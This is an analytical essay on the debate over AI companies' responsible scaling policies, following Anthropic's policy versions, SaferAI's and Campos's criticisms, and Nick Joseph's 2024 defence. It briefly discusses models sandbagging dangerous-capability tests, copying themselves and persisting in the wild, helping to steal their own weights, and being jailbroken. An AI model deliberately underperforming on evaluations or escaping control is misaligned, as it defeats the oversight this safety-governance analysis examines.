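# Are responsible scaling policies adequate? The dispute between Anthropic's defenders and SaferAI and other critics

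## The first scaling policy and the objections of 2023

A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is an AI company's published promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as those abilities appear. "Scaling" means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first RSP in September 2023. Other developers have since written similar policies under other names, and the general term for all of them is "safety framework". No law required Anthropic's first policy, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

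The idea came largely from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tested models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) outlines five parts. A company names the abilities it could not handle safely (limits) and the safeguards it would need (protections). It explains how it will catch early warning signs (evaluation), commits to pausing if the safeguards lag behind (response), and lets outsiders check that it keeps these commitments (accountability).

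Objections came within weeks, the fullest from Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which later rated the companies' frameworks. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and its *Responsible Scaling Policies* page still gathers the main posts.

### How version 1.0 worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. An ability that moves a model up a level is called a capability threshold.

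| Level | What the model can do | Security around the model | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic (a chess program, say) | None | None |
| ASL-2, including Claude 2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Keeps out opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, filters |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the model; states can do so only at significant expense | Experts try to extract dangerous help and fail; automated detection of misuse; fast repairs |
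| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Developers need to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic assumed that a thief could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. It therefore classified models by their knowledge and capabilities, regardless of what they refused to do.

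Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model, whereas the germs in a high-security laboratory already exist. It offered some guesses, such as a model that could copy itself and survive in the real world, but warned that the final version would probably look nothing like them. It promised to write proper ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic backed the policy with a commitment to pause. It promised to stop training or hold back a release whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to meet the next level's safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. This commitment lasted until version 3.0, in February 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge its models against a world without other companies' AI, so a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. That ruled out arguments from marginal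 risk, in which a company counts only the risk it adds beyond what other developers already cause.

A model can become dangerous partway through training, so Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before that point. The gap between the ability that triggers the warning and the ability that is dangerous is the safety buffer. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

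Suppose the warning signs appear at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 1 and finds nothing, then tests again just below 4 and detects the warning signs. Effective compute could still grow by half before reaching 6, so training could continue for a while as the testers finish. But the scheme only works if the danger really does appear at six times the effective compute of the warning signs. A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

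The tests also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to answer or has poor tools looks safer than it is. Anthropic promised to test with techniques close to its best, and conceded that nobody could establish a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

Under the first policy, if a new model in training reached four times the effective compute of the last one tested, staff would have trained a copy to stop refusing requests and given it a multiple-choice exam on dangerous biology. If the copy did well, they would have run a longer and harder test. A score above the warning mark on that test would have counted as a safety failure.

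If the ASL-3 protections for the weights are ready, Anthropic switches them on and training continues, provided the company has also written its ASL-4 tests. If they are not ready, training stops while staff work out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they write a better one, change the policy through the board, and resume training. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the protections are in place. If it has already reached ASL-3, Anthropic locks down the weights immediately, and senior staff, including the chief executive, meet to decide whether to delete them.

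Even if the protections are ready when training finishes, Anthropic cannot yet release the model or use it freely inside the company. World-class experts must first spend many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get serious help with a catastrophic attack, this time with the refusals and filters switched on. If a virologist gets past them and obtains an accurate, detailed protocol, Anthropic must fix the weakness, and the experts must try again and fail, before it can release the model. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the experts must also try to get such help by fine-tuning it.

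Anthropic published a warning mark for autonomy. It listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning mark if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for biology because it was still working out with outside experts which attacks to worry about.

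Anthropic could also imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. This is a narrow form of competitor clause, a provision that lets a company relax its policy if less careful rivals are ahead. METR suggested a much wider one, under which a company might keep scaling even though doing so was no longer safe, if it found the risk from other developers unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to say so openly to its employees, its board and the authorities.

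### What "adequate" can mean

People who call such a policy adequate or inadequate may be judging whether it reduces the risk a company causes, whether following it shows that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, or whether it makes good regulation more or less likely.

Christiano addressed all of these in October 2023. He thought Anthropic's policy did reduce risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures came late. He thought a very good policy, well carried out, might cut risk tenfold, but he did not think this made the remaining risk acceptable. He wrote that it would be reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible", and that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy. He expected voluntary policies to make regulation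 easier, since governments could build on working practice, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. But he did not want voluntary policies to replace regulation, because some companies would never sign up and the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

One of the main architects of scaling policies granted from the start that they would leave a lot of risk in place. Campos spends most of his effort showing the same thing.

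### Campos and the standard of proof

Campos posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* on 25 October 2023, under the name simeon_c. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and about ten months helping to write AI standards. His premise is that the company has to prove its case. If it cannot show that the risk is below an acceptable level, it has failed, and "we don't know" is a failure too. He describes ordinary risk management as six steps:

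1. Decide how much risk the project may run, in both likelihood and severity.
2. Search systematically for everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate how likely and how bad each risk is, and compare it with the limit.
4. Change the project until every risk falls within the limit.
5. Keep monitoring while the project runs.
6. Report to the people affected, above all to those who bear the risk.

He argued that tests for dangerous abilities belong in step 5, and that Anthropic and ARC Evals had started there, using the tests in place of the estimate that should have come earlier.

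Campos compared the ARC Evals outline with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The outline had companies name dangerous abilities, whereas under ISO 31000 an organisation specifies how much risk it may take and how it will measure likelihood. The standard also includes a wider analysis of causes, scenarios and controls than the outline's protections and tests. Campos noted, for example, that the scaling policies did not seem to cover abilities that become dangerous in combination. He also argued that without a stated risk limit, there is no standard for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic acknowledged in its ASL-3 security goal that a state might steal the weights if it spent enough, but gave no estimate of the consequences. Campos found least fault with accountability, where his main objection was that Anthropic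 planned to publish test results after release, when the public had already run much of the risk.

ISO 31000 is less demanding than it may sound, because each organisation chooses its own risk limit. A company could follow the standard and still choose a terrible limit, but it would at least have to choose one, which outsiders could then criticise. Campos himself reported that risk experts in the medical device industry consider the standard extremely weak.

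Campos ranked three failures above the rest, the first being that Anthropic hadn't quantified the risk. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model posed no threat of escaping by itself, partly because it was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world". "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Campos found the first two figures alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate anything below 1 in 1,000. Without a number, if a model did escape, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had just been unlucky. He wanted a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, whereas a capability threshold only describes what a model can do.

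This criticism holds up well, and Christiano's defence rather supports it. He put the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". That could still leave a chance of several percent that it would not. The public might want to argue about such a figure, and Anthropic had not put one in its policy. Campos's smaller charge, that Anthropic waved away misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intentions) as "speculative", is weaker. Version 1.0 uses that word for Anthropic's guesses about the higher safety levels, and it lists models that act against their designers' intent as one of two general sources of catastrophe.

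Campos took nuclear power as his model for doing better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and he cites about once in a million years for the best plants now running. He argued that nuclear engineers knew very little about rare accidents in the 1970s, but made estimates anyway and became more careful by making them. This was his answer to the possible objection that engineers understand reactors while nobody understands large AI models.

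The second failure on his list was the lack of any systematic search for risks. He pointed out that engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident could happen, and that at Fukushima everything went wrong at once. A policy built around a few known dangers will miss the others. He also reported asking forecasters and AI safety researchers around him how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, assuming that testers could measure abilities no better than they could then. Some gave answers above 1%, and the highest was 5%.

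These numbers are very rough, because Campos does not say how many people he asked or what each answered, and people who work on AI risk and know him are not a random sample. Even so, a 1% annual risk would be 100 times the core damage limit, and the event would be far worse than core damage.

By December 2026 Anthropic had been running models under ASL-3 safeguards for about 18 months without a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence against the 2023 objections. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of getting through 18 months without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^1.5, which is 98.5% for *p* = 1% and 92.6% for *p* = 5%. Almost everybody, including the most worried person Campos spoke to, should therefore have expected no catastrophe in that time. Someone who began evenly split between a 5% annual risk and no risk should now put about 48% on the 5%. If the risk really were 5% a year, the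 chance of having avoided a catastrophe would not fall below one in twenty for about 58 years. Records of thefts and near misses would provide more evidence, and much sooner.

The third failure was the competitor clause, which Campos named the "white knight clause". It lets a company worried about reckless rivals race ahead of them on the grounds that it is one of the good ones. Campos objected that every company believes this about itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say that they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say that they are preventing a concentration of power. The requirement to explain the decision to the authorities did little to reassure him, since a government alert enough to care would not have left the job to a company. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, and on this point he mainly criticized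 ARC Evals for offering the broad one.

### Would the policies help or hinder regulation?

Campos wanted to keep much of the detailed work, including the tests and safety margins, but inside a proper risk management system. In the meantime, he wanted the policies to have a less flattering name, "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and to open with a warning that the companies could not show them to be sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as law. He also wanted each company to name the rules it thought would be sufficient, and to promise to follow them if all its large competitors did the same under reliable enforcement. Finally, he wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts. For an ASL-3 system, the panel would estimate the yearly chance of theft by particular states, of catastrophic misuse, and of a serious accident before the ASL-4 tests raised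 an alarm. The method and most of the results would be public.

On 26 October, the day after Campos's post, METR edited its page. Readers had worried that the page seemed to present scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the edited paragraph, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future". It names no critic. The edit includes part of the warning Campos had asked for, but METR kept calling the policies "responsible".

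Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, found Campos's post frustrating. He agreed that current policies were insufficient, but commented, "that's not my crux and I don't think it's anyone else's crux either", meaning that the disagreement didn't depend on it. To him, the important question was whether weak policies now would lead to strong law later, and he thought Campos had given that question one small paragraph.

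Hubinger argued that a scaling policy is a workable form of pause. Campaigners were then calling for a halt to AI development, mostly without saying what would end it. Anyone who wants a pause, he argued, must have some condition in mind for lifting it, and that condition can go into a policy. Under his plan, companies would first promise to stop when their models reached certain abilities. Governments would then turn those promises into law, which is easier once most of an industry has signed up and only a few firms are pressing ahead. Later, when models became capable of seizing control, companies would have to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims, or stay paused. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew how to do that in 2023. One commenter replied that a company pausing until it feels safe is under the same competitive pressure that made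 it scale.

Campos expected the process to stall at the second stage. He thought companies would lobby for the weak version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic, and politicians would be unable to tell it from the strong one because the difference lay in technical details that nobody had quantified. He also doubted that there was time to fix a bad law afterwards. He asked for an example, from any industry, of a safety framework that had improved substantially within five years, and noted that aviation had needed decades and a series of crashes. Hubinger thought this assumed extremely fast AI progress, and that AI's growing economic importance would keep creating new chances to legislate. Both positions were political forecasts, and very little of the evidence available in 2023 could show which was right.

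Other critics cared less about risk management. Much of *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is about the name, which implies that scaling responsibly is possible and that a company should continue by default. They preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which a company would simply state when it would stop and when it would start again. They also called Anthropic's policy an IOU, because it left the row for ASL-4 blank, and that row would contain the hardest decisions. Both gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of producing ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first. The more sceptical speaker worried about the other 40%, in which Anthropic would have won the safety community's goodwill with a promise it didn't fulfil.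 He also feared that a company would learn to pass whatever test outsiders had agreed on, and that the test would then serve as permission to continue.

In later comments on LessWrong, again as simeon_c, Campos has not softened his criticism. He says that scaling policies made a confused notion standard, that nobody could fix it afterwards in policy discussions, and that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI is flawed as a result. People had been using "risk thresholds" to mean both a measurement that hints at risk, such as a test score, and a decision about how much risk to tolerate. Once the two are separated, he argues, a test score is only one possible warning sign, and a company could just as well tie its safeguards to what happens after release. His example is a limit of fewer than five bioterrorists a year getting past the model's defences.

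## Nick Joseph's defence of the policy in 2024

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, defended the policy in a long interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast. The interview took place on 30 May 2024 and came out on 22 August as Wiblin and Harris's *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task* (2024).

Joseph began by saying that colleagues had designed the policy and knew its details better than he did. He had experience of working under it, because all his team's plans for training Claude 3 depended on the results of the safety tests. Wiblin introduced him as a co-founder, though by his own account Joseph joined after OpenAI's safety leads had left, most of them to start Anthropic. Wiblin put critics' objections to him, including some collected on Twitter, but Campos was not part of the discussion and his name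 never comes up.

### The case for the policy

Joseph started with people who disagree about whether AI will ever be dangerous. He argued that someone who thinks models will never help to build a weapon has no reason to support precautions today, but might still agree that a company should take certain precautions if tests show its model can help build one. Wiblin asked whether any sceptics had changed their minds. Joseph said that some still saw no point in thinking about it, and pointed out that OpenAI and Google were putting out similar policies. Those policies show that the idea could spread among the largest developers, but they don't directly answer Wiblin's question about sceptics.

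The two sides also need to agree on when a model can do X. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, describes how hard this was in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite extensive work, including a large randomized trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". A sceptic and a worrier could both accept Joseph's conditional and still argue for years about whether a model had met it.

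Joseph also argued that the policy aligns commercial incentives with safety. Anthropic can't earn money from an ASL-3 model until it can deploy it safely, so the safety teams are under the same pressure as the product teams. The safeguards have to work, so spending a certain sum or trying hard is not enough to meet the requirement. He said someone on a safety team asked him roughly every week when ASL-3 would arrive, because the team's deadline depended on when a model reached that capability level rather than on a fixed date. About 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security.

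Karnofsky offers better evidence for this argument. He believes Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) than it would have without something like the policy, at least for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers worked on the necessary filters largely because the policy put pressure on them. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and the companies that resell Claude had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal only some people would have made this a priority, and the protection would have stayed weak. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

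But a company can get a blocked model to market either by building the safeguards or by deciding that the model doesn't need them. When Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed the next thresholds, because the company would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that one had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, the incentive that Joseph praised seems to work well only when the safeguards are within reach, since otherwise it gives everyone a reason to hope for a reassuring test result.

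Joseph also liked that the policy imposed restrictions only when models became dangerous. If he expected dangerous models in two years and they took ten, Anthropic would not have spent the extra years under heavy restrictions. Wiblin wondered whether the company should practise the stricter safeguards early, since planning for them is different from using them every day. Joseph thought this would sacrifice a lot of benefits and make Anthropic look crazy. He did favour practising the tests, though. Claude 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, and part of him found that silly, because it was only slightly better than GPT-4, which had been out for a long time without causing a catastrophe. But he thought it was worth practising in 2024, while mistakes did little harm, because later mistakes would do more.

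Joseph argued against an immediate pause on similar grounds. He said that because the benefits of AI were obvious and the catastrophic risks were not, only the most worried and careful companies would stop. He could imagine a later pause if a company could publish tests showing that its model was catastrophically dangerous, describe the safeguards it had tried and show that they had failed. It could then ask all the others to stop as well.

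### Good faith, auditors and the board

Wiblin quoted some of the policy's wording and asked who would decide what "unlikely", "significant" or "substantial" meant. Anthropic's own staff also decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, and a lot of money may depend on the result. Joseph accepted the criticism. He trusted his colleagues but agreed that the policy relied heavily on their good faith. He wanted to make it more concrete over time, but warned that if Anthropic specified something precisely and got it wrong, it would have to change the policy and lose some credibility.

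He mentioned whistleblower protection as one check. Anthropic had recently begun letting employees report breaches anonymously, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. The reports go to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer, and the commenter asked about employees who might prefer to report to a government. Anonymous reporting could catch a manager who skimps on the tests, but it doesn't help outsiders find out what "unlikely" means.

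Wiblin compared the policy to company accounts, which outside auditors have to check by law. Joseph said he would feel more comfortable with outside auditors too, but argued that accounting is an established profession with clear rules, while in 2024 there was no one everyone trusted to certify that a model could not copy itself across the internet. This is a fair answer for the hardest judgements but a weaker one for the rest of the policy, because an ordinary auditor could probably have checked whether Anthropic ran its tests on schedule. Anthropic had listed SOC 2, a common type of outside security audit, among its commitments for ASL-2, but it included outside audits of its wider safety measures only in its early guesses about ASL-4.

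The most common complaint from Twitter was that nothing legally stopped Anthropic from dropping the policy when it mattered. Joseph answered that the board had passed the policy and that people inside the company would resist ignoring it. He said he would refuse an order to train a model in breach of the rules, and his own team would refuse if he gave them that order. He found it "somewhat hard to imagine" anyone proposing to skip the policy for one model to make money. He did think it legitimate to amend the policy if a test proved far too easy and unrelated to the danger.

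Wiblin brought up OpenAI, which had long pointed to its nonprofit board as a safeguard. When that board had concerns, staff, and perhaps investors and the public, effectively overruled it. Joseph replied that Anthropic had put a lot of thought into its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors and will eventually elect most of them. He agreed that culture mattered too, and told listeners to look at companies' track records. If Anthropic publicly changed the policy in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks", he said, people should lose trust in the company.

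Both statements are narrower than they sound. The prediction is about someone skipping the rules for a single model, for money, so it would still hold if the board rewrote the rules after a long discussion for reasons it sincerely believed. Hardly any change could strike everyone as silly, since the people making it presumably think it is sensible. His standard is usable if it is read less literally, as a change that most informed outsiders think adds risk.

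The internal resistance Joseph described would protect the policy from a greedy executive, but it would do much less if staff came to see the policy as a mistake. Karnofsky, for one, pushed for about a year to remove the implied promise of a unilateral pause because he thought it was bad for safety.

### Promises that nobody knew how to keep

Wiblin's hardest question was about security. In its early sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic wanted theft of the weights to be prohibitively costly even for a state that had help from many employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected this level of security to require new research and several years of planning. Wiblin said that if ASL-4 models arrived before the security was ready, Anthropic would have to choose between a very long pause and a weaker policy, and that people might weaken the policy even if they did so "kicking and screaming".

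Joseph answered that "we should pause". Anthropic should then put all its efforts into safety and security, perhaps with help from outside experts. If that failed, it should publicly warn governments and other companies that the danger was imminent and that they should act too. He made an exception only for false alarms. His answer was consistent with Anthropic's official position. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its own policy.

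Wiblin pressed him on what would happen if months or years went by while less careful rivals kept going and the government did nothing. Joseph said this was like any other business risk, such as failing to build better models. He said Anthropic would not promise zero risk, and that it could accept a great deal of inconvenience, perhaps by letting only one person use the model. He added that people don't have to follow incentives, and gave the example that Wiblin could probably make much more money if he didn't host a podcast.

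That last reply is hard to reconcile with Joseph's own case for the policy, which relied on people following incentives. If staff work harder on safeguards because revenue depends on them, they will also be tempted by a looser policy when revenue depends on that.

He was also counting on the danger being obvious by then. He thought people were refusing to pause in 2024 because they didn't believe in the risks, and that Anthropic would later be able to make those risks "very immediate and tangible". Companies and governments would then want to act, he argued, because neither wants to be responsible for a disaster. Wiblin had some sympathy for this and mentioned the commentator Stefan Schubert, who uses "sleepwalk bias" for the assumption that people in the future will fail to act on an obvious problem.

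Karnofsky's experience supports Wiblin's objection more than Joseph's answer. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing such security within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without a pause, potentially lasting several years, or restrictions severe enough to amount to one. He also expected that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would appear to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment less than two years after Joseph gave his answer.

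### Probabilities and rivals

Wiblin had read a critic who wanted Anthropic to state probabilities, much as Campos had demanded. Joseph thought numbers were extremely useful inside the company, where he said people should estimate the danger and decide how much to accept. But he worried that if Anthropic published a figure such as "7%", people would assume somebody had calculated it. Anthropic had no data on 1,000 governments trying to steal its weights from which to calculate a success rate. The figure would come from its security experts' judgement, and Anthropic could not clearly explain how it knew the figure was right.

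Wiblin replied that the company might privately put the chance of theft at 1%, 2% or 3% a year while telling the public that theft was "very unlikely", and governments would think there was nothing to worry about. He admitted that a number would not restrain a dishonest company, which could always claim to be under the limit. Even so, Joseph's objection is a reason to publish estimates with a clear warning about where they come from, because if they are good enough to guide the staff who run the risk, they seem good enough to share with the people exposed to it.

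Wiblin described the competitor clause as letting Anthropic do things it thought were dangerous if a less careful company was far enough ahead. Joseph said the clause was not a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for a company falling behind commercially. He called it more of a last resort for some final race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do everything humans can), when the stakes might be so high that going ahead was the best option.

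Version 1.0 was stricter than either Joseph or Campos made it sound. Its exception required an extreme emergency and consultation with governments, and Joseph mentioned neither. If a senior manager who worked under the policy remembered the exception as broader than it was, Campos had some reason to worry about how a company would use it under pressure.

### Joseph's own worries

Asked for his biggest reservations, Joseph named weak elicitation first. Testers can never show that they have drawn out everything a model can do, because a better researcher might draw out more. Anthropic therefore needed some of its best researchers to help with the tests. A future model might also fail the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and do it badly enough for the company to notice in time, but he said this was not certain. He also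 worried about risks that nobody had foreseen or that arrived earlier than expected. Campos had likewise complained that there was no systematic search for such risks. Joseph's informal remedy was to invite people outside Anthropic to think up new threats and write tests for them.

Wiblin then asked about the safety buffer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, had argued that a sixfold buffer was too small if Anthropic tested only after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model might improve suddenly, or testers might miss something, and the model could be dangerous by the next check. Anthropic would then have to consider deleting a model that had cost a lot to train.

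Joseph called the size of the buffer a judgement call. He said the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the gap the policy allowed, which is why his colleagues had tested Claude 3 partway through training. He also said Anthropic didn't really know how much effective compute separated its warning signs from the real danger. The company made a similar concession in writing that October. He said the clearest sign of too small a buffer would be a model that showed no warning signs, followed by one that went straight past them and looked really dangerous, but he acknowledged that by then the failure would already have happened.

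Joseph made the policy sound less cautious than it was on one detail. Wiblin thought a model had to succeed half the time at the autonomy tasks to reach the threshold, and Joseph, who didn't remember the exact thresholds, defended this as a measure of reliability. The threshold was actually passing 50% of the tasks, and a 10% success rate was enough to pass each one. Joseph himself went on to explain why the bar should be so low, saying that it is often easier to train a model from 10% success to 70% than from zero to 10%.

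### Regulation and Wiblin's verdict

Joseph said more than once that scaling policies could not replace regulation. Only a law can bind a developer that has no policy, and he thought strict requirements would ultimately have to come from regulators. But he didn't think anyone yet knew which tests a law should require. He hoped that several companies would try different approaches and publish the results, and that lawmakers would learn from them. Karnofsky later found that policymakers were much more willing to require what companies already did. By his account, though, no government had come close to requiring a pause or any specific, ambitious safeguard.

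Wiblin concluded that the policies were "a solid step forward" and probably a very good way to learn what works in practice. He thought they would eventually have to become law, with outside groups or auditors running them, to achieve their full potential. He didn't blame Anthropic for the security problem, which he thought all the AI companies together probably couldn't solve without governments. Joseph was more optimistic that governments would act once the danger was plain, but he did not dispute that they would have to. He differed from Campos mainly in wanting companies to experiment first, so that lawmakers could then copy what worked. Campos feared that this would put into law whatever the companies had found convenient.

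## Revisions, outside ratings and new laws, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic replaced its first policy on 15 October 2024, less than two months after the Joseph interview. SaferAI thought the new version was worse and cut the company's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected that Anthropic had replaced figures outsiders could check with descriptions they would have to take on trust. It gave the example of autonomy, where a model reached the warning mark under version 1.0 by passing half of a published list of tasks, while version 2.0 drew the line at the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job.

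### What version 2.0 changed

SaferAI was right that the new policy was vague. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) puts the new threshold at fully automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which the company would judge by "representative tasks" that it did not list. A model could also cross the threshold by speeding up AI progress so much that the world's best model gained two years' worth of effective compute in one. Anthropic did quantify this second test. It estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year (4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training), so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or very roughly 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal guess, and a 1,000-fold gain would be hard to measure, but outsiders could at least dispute the figure.

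SaferAI's example also compares two different abilities. Anthropic had meant the old task list to catch models that might copy themselves and survive on their own. In version 2.0 it demoted that ability to a "checkpoint", defined by a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the old threshold required ASL-3 safeguards, while reaching the checkpoint required only more testing and that Anthropic "aim" to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities needed ASL-3. It may have been right, but raising the threshold for safeguards matters more than making it vaguer, and SaferAI's example shows only that it became vaguer.

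Anthropic had also found some of its own fixed rules inconvenient after a year of working under them. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company admitted to a few lapses. Staff had finished one set of tests three days late, had been unsure how to record changes to placeholder tests, and had left out some standard techniques that might have raised a model's scores slightly. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance with the policy.

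A three-day delay is a poor argument for looser rules. The missing techniques are a case of weak elicitation, Joseph's biggest worry, and if anything seem to call for stricter rules. Anthropic gave better reasons in the policy's changelog. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical, and a fixed test can miss a new danger or be triggered far too early. Testing every three months had left staff too little time to improve the tests, so the company moved to every six. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, which it considered too uncertain.

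One change brought the policy close to Campos's rule that "we don't know" counts as a failure. In version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless it triggered a predefined test. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat it as having crossed that threshold. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether the case is good enough.

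A footnote in version 2.0, however, loosened the policy. Version 1.0 had ruled out arguments from marginal risk and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Under the footnote, if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This is much closer to the broad competitor clause that Campos had attacked in 2023, and Anthropic left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes.

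Anthropic also moved towards using outside auditors, which Wiblin had asked Joseph about. It promised to commission a third-party review roughly once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers would not judge whether its decisions had been good.

### Two tests in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, so it applied them as a "precautionary and provisional" step. They included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' prompts and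 the model's answers for dangerous weapons content), rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and tighter security around the weights.

This is the best evidence from the period for Joseph's side. Anthropic accepted real burdens because of a doubt, though no law required it to. It did so under a rule that SaferAI had marked down as part of a weaker policy. But the test was fairly mild, because the safeguards were ready when the model was, and the company didn't have to decide whether to hold back a finished product.

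Anthropic had also just made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 security is meant to stop people, including Anthropic's own employees, from stealing the weights. Version 2.0 made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), widened the exception to insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

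So "sophisticated" describes an employee's access, regardless of skill. A disgruntled junior engineer with the right permissions counts. Anthropic called the change minor, which it might be if only a few dozen people could get such access. If most of the research staff could, the standard no longer covered theft by the people best placed to commit it. Anthropic did not say how many people could, and it should expect people to ask, because it met the standard a week after narrowing it.

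Lovely's own criticism was that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had now put a model under ASL-3 safeguards, apparently without having defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that since October 2024 ASLs had referred to sets of safeguards. After publication, the company added that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4.

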